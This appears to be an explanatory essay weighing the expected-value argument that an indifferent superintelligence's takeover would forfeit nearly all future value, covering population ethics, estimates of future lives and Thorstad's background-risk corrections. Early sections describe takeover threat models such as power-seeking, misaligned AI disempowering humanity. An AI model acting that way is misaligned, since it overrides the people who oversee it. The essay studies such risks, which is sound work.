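# Would an Indifferent Superintelligence Mean the Loss of All Future Value? How to Judge the Argument and Its Expected-Value Reasoning

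## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people support it for the ordinary reason that a dangerous technology could kill them or people they love. Another argument for it depends more on the size of the future than on the people alive now. It has four steps.

1. An AI far more capable than humans may end up with goals that its makers did not intend and do not share.
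2. If such an AI takes control of the world, the future is worth almost nothing, even if the AI bears nobody any ill will.
3. If humans keep control, the future could be vast, and good.
4. The worth of an action is its expected value. So even a very small cut in the probability of a takeover is worth an enormous amount, more than almost anything else the same money could buy.

The first premise is weaker than what its best-known defenders believe. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold in their book that humans lose control by default if anyone builds superhuman AI. The four-step argument requires only that humans may lose control. Someone who thinks a takeover quite unlikely can still accept the conclusion, provided the chance is above zero and money can change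 it. This explains much of the argument's appeal and much of critics' suspicion of it.

A reader can also accept the first half of the argument without the second. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a six-premise argument that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. He did not address what people could do to lower the risk, or how such work compares with work on other problems. Steps 3 and 4 are an attempt at that comparison.

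### Where the argument came from

The ethical half of the argument predates its use for AI. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed. Killing everyone would end that history, whereas the surviving 1 per cent might continue it.

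Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost sum of happiness. Others see little value in such a sum and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, whose highest achievements would come in future centuries. So a person need not be a utilitarian to think extinction uniquely bad. But the numerical version of the argument relies on adding up value, so the second group may not fully accept it.

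Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, moved the comparison from one planet to the reachable universe. He argued that every delay in settling space forfeits lives that people could have lived there, but that for a utilitarian the risk of never settling it matters far more. Reducing that risk should therefore be "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living, which he called a weak assumption. He also assumed that outcomes should be valued by adding up everyone's welfare without discounting it by date, though he thought that a view only partly of this kind would lead to much the same conclusion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to argue for attention to the far future typically mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion into space, whereas Bostrom meant the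 loss from a late one.

Parfit was writing about nuclear war, and Bostrom about any event that could cut the future short. The link to AI came largely from Yudkowsky, who wrote a chapter on AI for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). In his view, an AI need not be malicious to cause disaster. His best-known line on the subject, repeated in the essay *But why would the AI kill us*, is that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but people are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

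Yudkowsky later broke the idea into separate claims and challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to name the ones he denied. Caplan (2016) published the list with his replies. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence can serve any goal that can be stated compactly, so a very clever machine is not automatically a kind one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for very different goals. Yudkowsky illustrated it with an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI isn't hostile to people, but they are made of material it could turn into paperclips. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge. An opponent can apparently accept the weak form of premise 1 without much difficulty.

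An AI takeover, however, differs from Parfit's third outcome, in which a war kills everyone and leaves the planet empty. After a takeover, an agent would still be turning matter and energy into something, and whether that something has any worth is a separate question. Premise 2 therefore needs its own defence, which neither Parfit nor Bostrom gave.

### What the terms mean

A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. The system must also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would do. The argument's four steps don't depend on how far the system exceeds human ability, as long as it can take control and keep it.

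An AI is *aligned* if its goals are the ones people meant it to have, and *unaligned* otherwise. An unaligned AI may still be very good at pursuing its goals.

*Indifference* means giving human welfare no weight as an end. An indifferent AI may look after people while they are useful to it, and may destroy them without malice when they are in its way. A hostile AI, by contrast, would want people to fare badly, and could deliberately make a future worse than one with no one in it.

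An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which unaligned AI, rather than humanity, decides what happens to the world's resources. Humans may or may not survive it. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom defined it slightly differently in 2003, as an outcome that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The difference matters because a superintelligence built on Earth is itself Earth-originating intelligent life. If it killed every human and carried on, the first half of Bostrom's definition would not apply, and calling the outcome an existential catastrophe would require arguing that the superintelligence's future falls drastically short of what was possible. An existential catastrophe also does not require human *extinction*. *Beyond Existential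 Risk* (2026) includes the case of a misaligned AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

"Takeover" and "existential catastrophe" have different meanings here. If they meant the same thing, premise 2 would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. Carlsmith also distinguishes them. His sixth premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and he gives that premise its own probability.

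The last term, *lock-in*, means that some arrangement of values, institutions or power becomes effectively permanent. If humans reversed a takeover after a century, they would lose that century and be left with whatever damage it had done, so premise 2 depends on the AI's control being locked in. Humans can lock things in too, so avoiding a takeover does not guarantee that the future stays open. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space among the matters that people could settle for good once advanced AI exists.

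### Expected value and the formula

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a chapter from an online textbook on utilitarianism, illustrates this with a choice between two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. B's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 lives, against 1 for A, so a person who maximises expected value gives to B, even though saving exactly 10 people is not one of B's possible outcomes. A third charity with a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people also has an expected value of 10 lives. Continuing to lower the probability and raise the number of people saved leads to the puzzles that philosophers call fanaticism and Pascal's mugging.

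Applying the rule to whole futures requires a scale, on which 0 is extinction with no morally valuable successor and 1 is the best feasible future. Values can be negative, since a future full of suffering could be worse than an empty one. If AI took over and filled the galaxy with minds whose lives went well and mattered, that future would score above 0, perhaps far above, even without humans. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point in principle. In answering the question *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they reject the charge of "speciesism" and argue that a rush to superintelligence would also ruin the hope of a good future shared with other kinds of mind.

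The gain from a programme that makes a takeover less likely is then:

gain = (change in probability of takeover) × (value of the human-run future − value of the AI-run future) × (size of the future)

A reduction in the probability counts as a positive change. The size of the future is the amount of good in the best feasible future, measured in units of one good life, so a future worth 0.5 on the scale contains half that amount. Measuring saved lives and future lives in the same unit is a moral assumption that not everyone accepts.

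The formula follows from the definition of expected value. Let p be the probability of takeover, d the programme's cut to that probability, H the value of the human-run future, A the value of the AI-run future, and N the size. Without the programme, the expected value of the future is N × [pA + (1 − p)H]. With it, the expected value is N × [(p − d)A + (1 − p + d)H]. Subtracting the first from the second leaves N × d × (H − A).

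The chance of a takeover, p, cancels out, so two people who put it at 5 per cent and at 50 per cent will value the same cut equally if they agree on the other terms. They may well disagree about how large a cut a given sum of money can buy. The sign of the gain depends entirely on H − A. If the AI-run future were as good as the human-run one, the gain would be zero however vast the future, and if it were better, the programme would do harm. H is an average over every future in which AI does not take over, including those in which people wreck things by themselves.

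The formula above leaves out any effect an action has on how good the future will be if no catastrophe happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of an action into this effect, which it calls trajectory impact, and existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. Existential impact has the form of the formula, with the value of a catastrophe set at zero. The paper's example is a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to nothing, but makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future is worth 1 when humanity survives without that government, the existential impact is a gain of 0.01 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05, so the world is worse off by 0.04, although it is safer. A safety programme could also have side effects of this sort, for instance if it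 left very few people in control of AI.

### A billion dollars, spent in one of two ways

Suppose that a foundation can spend 1 billion dollars on an AI safety programme that would lower the probability of an AI takeover by one in 100,000, for example from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent. The one in 100,000 is invented, and it is hard to imagine a study that could support it, because a takeover would happen at most once and nobody could observe its probability before or after the programme.

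The alternative is to spend the same billion on saving lives now, which would save 200,000 people at about 5,000 dollars a life. The 5,000-dollar figure is close to current estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), last updated in November 2025. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell puts the average cost of saving a life at 3,500 dollars for vitamin A supplements, 4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, 4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants, and 5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for the vitamin A programme "very strong" and the evidence for the other three "exceptionally strong".

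It is less certain that a whole billion dollars would go as far. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the organisation directed 427 million dollars in its 2025 metrics year and expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives, counting only grants with a primary aim of reducing mortality. An extra billion would be more than twice that year's total. GiveWell funds the most cost-effective opportunities first, and warns that the cost of saving a life may rise quickly if the money it directs grows fast. If saving a life cost 10,000 dollars, the billion would save 100,000 people instead of 200,000. An error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty about the safety programme, so 200,000 lives can remain the number that programme has to exceed.

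## Decide whose loss counts

Nearly all of the good lives that make up N, the size of the future, would belong to people who do not exist yet and never will if humanity dies out. Whether their absence is a loss is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. Anyone who speaks of the "loss of all future value" assumes that it is a loss.

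Parfit thought extinction would be much worse than a war with survivors, and the deaths alone cannot explain why. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters and how much.

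Three outcomes bring out the disagreement:

- *Empty*: everyone dies, and no minds of any kind follow.
- *Successors*: everyone dies, and the AI that replaces them builds a vast and flourishing civilisation. Suppose for now that these AIs are moral patients, meaning that their welfare matters for its own sake.
- *Earthbound*: nobody dies early, and humans live well for as long as the Earth stays habitable, but they never leave it.

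### Five views of the three outcomes

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. An extra good life always improves the outcome, by the same amount no matter how many people there already are.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life's wellbeing before summing. If that amount is 2, a life at 10 adds 8, a life at 2 adds nothing, and a life at 1 makes the world worse by 1, even though that life is worth living. One motive for the subtraction is that it favours long lives: one life at 10 counts for 8, while two short lives at 5 each count for only 6 together. This could matter a lot for digital minds. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mogensen discusses, predicts that an economy of scanned and copied human minds would make heavy use of "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do a single task. A vast population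 of such copies might have negative total value.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan that morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people".

The procreation asymmetry applies that neutrality only to happy lives. Adding a happy life makes the outcome neither better nor worse, but adding a miserable one makes it worse. So on this view, we have no duty to create people just because they would be happy, but we do have a duty not to create people who would be miserable.

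Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness. At the extreme, negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view would favour using a weapon that killed every human instantly and painlessly. Mogensen corrects the objection: animals would go on suffering afterwards, so the view would favour the end of every creature that can suffer. He adds that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, though many hold milder views that keep part of its central idea.

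| View | Empty | Successors | Earthbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Worst of the three | Best, if its population is the largest | Much better than Empty, far short of what was possible |
| Critical-level | Bad, if the lives it prevents would have been above the critical level | Best, if most of its many lives are well above that level | Good, on the same condition |
| Person-affecting | Bad for the eight billion who die | Exactly as bad | No loss to anyone |
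| Asymmetry | Bad for the eight billion who die | As bad for them; happy AIs add nothing, miserable ones make it worse | Good for people now alive; later happy lives add nothing, miserable ones count against it |
| Suffering-focused (extreme form) | Best or equal best, since nobody suffers afterwards | Worse than Empty if it contains much suffering | Worse than Empty, since some people in every generation suffer |

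The total view can rank Successors above Earthbound even though an AI kills everyone in Successors, which may surprise people who came to the view through worries about AI. A defender of the total view who opposes an AI takeover is therefore relying on a forecast that the AI's civilisation would be small or bad, or would contain no one who matters.

Earthbound is also awkward for the total view. According to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, such views imply that nearly all of the expected value or disvalue of a human future lies in scenarios where people settle space. A permanent failure to leave Earth would then count as an existential catastrophe, even though it harms nobody and everyone lives well.

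### The case for counting possible people

The main argument for counting possible people begins with conception. Each person comes from one particular egg and one particular sperm, and a delay of even a moment would probably have produced somebody else. Any large policy changes who meets whom, and when, so after enough time it will have produced an entirely different set of people.

Parfit used this fact in a case about a community that can conserve its natural resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. Here it is with invented numbers:

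| Policy | People now alive | People after two centuries | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 10 people at 7 | 10 people at 9 | 160 |
| Deplete | The same 10 people at 8 | 10 different people at 3 | 110 |

Depletion benefits everyone now alive. It isn't worse for the ten later people at 3, because their lives are worth living and they would never have existed under conservation. Since depletion is worse for nobody, a person-affecting view gives no grounds for calling it the worse policy, yet most people think it plainly is. This conflict is the non-identity problem, and many philosophers have taken it as a reason to give up person-affecting views in favour of the total view or something like it.

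Parfit (2016) made a related point against people who deny that outcomes can be better or worse in an impersonal sense. On their view, a world where everyone's life was full of suffering would be no worse than one where everyone had a very good life.

These cases establish less than the astronomical argument requires. In the example above, ten people live after two centuries under either policy. A person can agree that it is better for those ten to live well, whoever they are, and still be neutral about whether ten people exist, or ten trillion, or none. To treat extinction as a loss of future lives, one must also believe that it is better for more happy people to exist.

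The asymmetry provides part of the support for that further claim. If the misery a possible child would suffer is a reason against creating the child, it is hard to explain why the happiness another possible child would enjoy is no reason in favour. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, go further and dispute the common assumption that never existing cannot harm merely possible people.

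### The case against

The total view has its own unwelcome result, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. As the encyclopedia's older entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) gives it, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. An ethics handout from Pomona College (2021) shows the first steps towards it:

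| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 at 1.0 and 100 at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. So B is no worse than A. Ten rounds of these two steps lead to 102,400 people at about 0.11 each, a total of about 11,000, and none of them has the good life that the first 100 people had.

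The AI argument makes a milder trade, since its defenders expect future lives to be very good. But it relies on the same rule, that enough extra lives can outweigh any loss to the people already there. Owen Clifton of Queen's University raises a related objection in *Does the Value of Rational Activity Explain the Badness of Human Extinction?* Losing a utopia seems terrible in a way that losing a dystopia does not, even though the dystopia may contain more net happiness. For example, a trillion people with a happiness of 1 each have twice the total happiness of ten billion people with 50 each.

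A critical level helps only partly. Parfit observed that such views still imply a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion, with lives slightly above the critical level in place of lives slightly above zero. They also imply that creating one miserable person can be better than creating several people with mildly good lives. With a critical level of 2, adding one life at −5 subtracts 7 from the total, while adding ten lives at 1 subtracts 10.

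Another repair gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy or scientific understanding and one for simple pleasures. Any difference in the first score outweighs every difference in the second. This blocks the repugnant conclusion if lives barely worth living contain only simple pleasures, but it requires a sharp line between the two kinds of good. Budolfson and Spears (2022) write in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs show nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other plausible principle. This weakens the repugnant conclusion as an objection to the total view in particular.

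Neutrality about adding happy lives also has a problem, which John Broome showed using very small populations. Mogensen works through several such examples. In one, a single person has a welfare level of 5. On the neutral view, adding a second person at 1 makes things no worse. A world with both people at 4 has more total welfare than the world with 5 and 1, and shares it equally, so it seems better. It follows that two people at 4 are no worse than one person at 5. Yet the first person has lost a unit of welfare, and the only other change, adding a happy person, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out something bad.

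This greed protects the asymmetry from a well-known objection. Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry favours letting humanity die out, because some future people would be miserable and the happiness of the others would count for nothing. His argument assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad overall. The example of the two people at 4 shows that defenders of the asymmetry already have good reason to reject that assumption.

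Neutrality can also cancel out good things. Suppose one world has a single person at 5, and another has that same person at 6 and a second person at 1. Two people at 5 would be better than the world with 6 and 1, but a neutral view says they are no better than one person at 5 alone. So the world with 6 and 1 cannot be better than the world with one person at 5 either, even though the first person has gained. Earthbound has the same structure when compared with Empty, because it gives people now alive more years and also adds billions of later lives. A defender of the asymmetry may therefore struggle to say that humanity's survival is better than its death, which counts seriously against the view.

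### Reasons that do not add up lives

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad for reasons that have little to do with the welfare of people who never come to exist. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value depends on others living after them. If people knew that humanity was about to end, many would become despondent and lose their attachment to what now gives their lives value. A scientist, for example, would have little reason to begin work on a cure that was fifty years away. Scheffler also finds a conservative element in valuing, since to value singing, friendship or family celebrations is partly to want them to continue.

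The first half of this account is about the living, and it applies most strongly when they can see the end coming. A takeover that killed everyone without warning would leave projects unfinished but cause no despair. The second half applies with or without warning. In Successors, some of what Scheffler has in mind might survive if the AIs kept up human practices, though an indifferent AI would have no obvious reason to.

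Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two answers to the question of why humanity should survive. The first is that there is reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to sustain humanity. Fanciullo explains the second answer by comparing humanity to wonders of nature and great works of art. Someone who values a cathedral for its own sake wants to preserve it, but has no similar reason to build a thousand more. On this account, nothing essential is lost in Earthbound, while humanity is lost in Successors, however well the AIs live.

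Frick objects to the first answer partly because it treats people as interchangeable. *Against conditional beneficence* replies that utilitarians can also care about each individual, and need not care about the total for its own sake. Greedy neutrality is a harder problem for Frick. He wants to stay neutral about extra happy lives while also counting the value of humanity, but Mogensen argues that this neutrality could cancel out that value as well.

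Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a narrower conclusion in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She works within contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Only actual people can object to a principle in this way, so only the last two reasons count. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered for it, the resulting extinction would wrong no one. Henry Sidgwick, a total utilitarian, called the same choice "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

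Contractualism judges conduct and does not directly rank outcomes. It applies most clearly to the people who build a dangerous AI system. They impose a risk of death on billions of others who never agreed to it, which is a strong objection to building the system even if the risk is small and we give the future no weight.

### Three different concerns

*‘Humanity’* notes that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways without clearly agreeing on what it means. Talk of "saving humanity" can express concern for the people now alive, for the human species, or for welfare wherever it occurs. An outcome that is bad for one of these is usually bad for the others, but not always. Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people is a disaster for the living, but the species survives it. Universal voluntary childlessness ends the species but may harm no one. Successors is a disaster for the living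 and for the species, but may contain more welfare than humans could ever have had.

Concern for the species also depends on who counts as a member. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but with billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and still much like them. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is might accept these minds but reject descendants who had become radically alien. Someone who mainly wants good values to govern the future could accept very strange descendants, provided they changed for good reasons. In most versions of the story, neither person would accept an unaligned AI as a successor, because its goals come from a failure to give it the intended ones.

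Concern for welfare wherever it occurs has to include animals, which complicates even Earthbound. Mogensen cites estimates that, over forty years, the numbers of land vertebrates fell by 28 per cent on average and those of marine vertebrates by 22 per cent. If wild animals have lives worth living, then on the total view those missing animals are a loss, and enough of them could outweigh the human gain. A critical level set high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion reverses the judgement, because most animals' lives would probably fall below it. Mogensen concludes that, on that view, the world would be better without almost all animals. Farmed animals raise the opposite worry, since the United States produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007 and many people believe those birds have lives not worth living.

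### How far each view carries the argument

On the total view, the loss grows with the number of good lives that extinction prevents. If that number is astronomical, the eight billion deaths hardly affect the sum. The same holds on a critical-level view if the average future life is above the critical level, but if the average is below it, a larger future is worse. Under the asymmetry, a takeover that created vast numbers of suffering minds would matter enormously, but one that only prevented happy lives would not. The more extreme suffering-focused views may count extinction as an improvement. Views that put a fixed limit on total value can also keep the loss far below astronomical size.

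Person-affecting views limit the loss to about eight billion deaths, and Finneron-Burns's reasons likewise concern only the harm to the living. Scheffler and Frick add to this loss, perhaps greatly, but the amount they add does not grow with the number of people who might have lived.

Eight billion deaths are still enough to make a takeover worth preventing. If a takeover would kill everyone, the hypothetical billion-dollar programme that cuts its probability by one in 100,000 prevents 80,000 deaths in expectation. Spending the same money on saving lives now prevents 200,000, or 2.5 times as many. The programme would have to cut the probability by one in 40,000 to match that. Someone who counts only the living would therefore compare AI safety with other causes on the same terms. The case for it then depends on how much risk a billion dollars can remove and on what existing people stand to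 gain from superintelligence, which Bostrom modelled in 2026.

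## Estimate how large the lost future is

Anyone who counts future lives needs a figure for N, the size of the best feasible future. Published figures run from 10^14 (a hundred trillion) to 10^58 lives. Most come from multiplying the number of people who could live in a century by a number of centuries, so they describe what is possible, which may be very far from what is likely.

### Where the zeros come from

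Bostrom's lowest figure, from 2013, is 10^16 lives. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, or 10^7 centuries, and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives for a hundred years, that makes 10^9 lives a century, or 10^16 in total. The estimate is cautious about population, since a billion is only about an eighth of the present number, but not at all cautious about duration.

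Bostrom's figure of 10^23, from *Astronomical Waste*, is the number of people who could be alive at one time, not the total who could ever live. He multiplied about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, by 10^10 biological humans around each. If each person lives a hundred years, the figure is also the number of lives per century, or about 30 trillion per second. He wanted a rate because he was asking how much would be lost by delaying space settlement. The total also depends on how long the population lasts, and a supercluster that stayed full for a billion years would hold 10^30 lives.

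The 10^52 figure is also Bostrom's. He divides 10^54 years of human experience running on computers by a hundred years per life. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reached a similar number in easier steps. The Sun gives out roughly 10^26 watts. If 1 per cent of that ran digital minds at 20 watts each, about what a human brain uses, it would support around 10^23 of them. Multiplying by the Milky Way's roughly 10^11 stars gives 10^34 minds, and multiplying by the 8 billion or so galaxies that may be within reach gives about 10^44. If that population lasted for 10^10 centuries, the total would be 10^54 lives. This is a hundred times Bostrom's figure, which is a small difference for estimates of this kind.

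Going from 10^16 to 10^54 adds 38 zeros:

| Change in assumption | Zeros added |
|---|---|
| The Earth supports ten billion people, not one billion | 1 |
| People use all of the Sun's energy, not only what reaches the Earth | 9 |
| Minds run on computers | 4 |
| People settle every star in the Milky Way | 11 |
| They settle 8 billion galaxies | 10 |
| They last a trillion years, not a billion | 3 |

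Spreading into space accounts for 30 of the 38 zeros. Bostrom's figures give a larger role to digital minds. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he estimated at least 10^35 lives for biological humans and 10^58 with digital minds, so digital minds seem to add 23 zeros. But he allowed only a billion biological people per star, whereas Newberry puts them in artificial habitats that capture all of a star's light. Newberry mistakenly gives 10^25 biological lives per century for the Milky Way, but his inputs multiply to about 10^30, and the table follows the inputs. In both Bostrom's and Newberry's estimates, most of the zeros depend on settling space or on digital minds that count morally, and very few depend on lasting longer.

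### From possible lives to expected lives

Newberry estimated the expected number of future lives by weighting each scenario by its probability. Research on the age of our species suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 a year, and mammal species typically last between one and ten million years. For a humanity that never leaves the Earth, he therefore assumed a million years with 11 billion lives a century, which gives about 10^14 lives. His best guess rose to 10^30 when he included space and digital minds.

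That average depends heavily on improbable scenarios. Newberry imagines a sceptic who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. A full Solar System would hold about 10^27 lives, so this sceptic should still expect 10^23 lives. (Newberry reports 10^28, which does not follow from his stated inputs.) The expected number stays enormous unless the sceptic puts the chance of settlement close to zero.

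The doomsday argument claims that such credences should be tiny. If 10^30 people will live, we are among the very first, which would be a remarkable coincidence, so we should suspect the total is much smaller. Newberry replies that this reasoning is contentious. One rival principle holds that a person should think their own existence more likely if more people exist in total, and this exactly cancels the doomsday effect. He adds that the argument could at most set a starting estimate, which other evidence should then revise.

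### Why a risky future is a short one

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a simpler objection in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts the total view and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument, and asks how long humanity will survive to use this room.

Suppose each century of human life is worth v, humanity faces the same risk of extinction r in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum:

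v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20 per cent this comes to 0.8/0.2, or 4 centuries. With r at 0.1 per cent it is 0.999/0.001, or 999 centuries.

Suppose an action lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later centuries, or v/r in total. The expected gain is f × r × v/r = f × v, which does not depend on r.

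If this century's risk is 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut lowers it to 18 per cent and raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. Survival is worth 5 centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the same proportional cut adds only 0.01 percentage points, but survival is worth 1,000 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century of human life, however many lives the galaxy could hold later.

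Removing a tenth of a large risk may take more work than removing a tenth of a small one, so it may be fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. A cut of d percentage points is worth d × v/r, so the pessimist, who thinks the risk is high, should value it less. Suppose a century holds ten billion lives. The billion-dollar programme that lowers the risk by one in 100,000 then saves 500,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 20 per cent, and 100 million if it is 0.1 per cent. The pessimist's figure is 200 times lower because humanity, if it survives this century, will probably die out in one of the next few. Even so, 500,000 is more than the 200,000 lives that the same money could save now. Thorstad's model removes the astronomical number but does not by itself show that safety work is a bad use of money.

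Assuming that every century is worth the same seems to undervalue the future, since populations might grow. Let v be the value of this century. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk per century is 20 per cent and 500v when it is 0.02 per cent. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled an expanding sphere of space, the same cut is worth about 60v at 20 per cent risk and 75 billion v at 0.02 per cent. Growth can therefore make the cut astronomically valuable, but only for people who already think the risk is low. If every century is worth the same and the risk is 20 per cent, even a 10 per cent cut in the risk of every century, for ever, is worth only five-ninths of v.

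### Three corrections to the published numbers

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied this reasoning to well-known estimates.

The first mistake is to treat risk over the whole future as something people today can change directly. Bostrom's 2013 argument counts each tiny cut in risk as a small chance of securing all 10^16 lives. But if the risk is the same in every century, even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries requires a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists estimate for this century. A tiny cut in risk over the whole future therefore requires a huge cut in the risk in each century, and later generations would have to make most of those cuts.

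The second is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other things that could end humanity after it escapes the one in question. Thorstad recalculated several published population figures with the same total risk in every century:

| Scenario | Published lives | At 20% risk per century | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 5 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
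| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

The figures for the Solar System and the Milky Way are still enormous because Thorstad makes the generous assumption that the population is spread evenly over time, as if the galaxy were already full. Crossing the Milky Way would take about 1,000 centuries even at the speed of light. At a 20 per cent risk per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 10^97.

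Background risk also changes cost estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered spending 250 billion dollars to remove 1 per cent of the risk of biological catastrophe, assuming that humanity would otherwise last another million years, or 10,000 centuries. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century, a permanent reduction in yearly risk counts as only 25 centuries instead of 10,000, so each life-year costs 400 times as much. If the programme lowers the risk in this century alone, as in the first correction, it counts as 5 centuries and the cost rises by another factor of five. One of their three estimates rises from 18–50 dollars per life-year to 7,100–20,000 if the reduction is permanent, and to 35,000–100,000 if it lasts only this century. Thorstad puts the best global health programmes at about 100 dollars per life-year. The result is very sensitive to the assumed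 risk. At 1 per cent per century, the cost changes little if the reduction is permanent and rises about a hundredfold if it lasts only this century.

The third mistake is to assume that the population will grow to fill whatever room it has. Women had more than five children each on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and demographers expect the world population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. If the average settles at 1.66 children per woman, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born, even with no risk of extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill's estimate for Earth is more than a million times larger. Some groups have many more children than others and might eventually reverse the decline, but birth rates are falling among them too.

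Slower expansion weakens the case for spending on survival, even if humanity settles the stars. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on humanity's survival with using it to buy 10,000 years of healthy life now. If settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, spending on survival has the higher expected value when the risk of extinction is below about 1.34 per cent per century. When Thorstad assumed that each colony grows for a thousand years before sending out the next, the threshold fell to 0.145 per cent.

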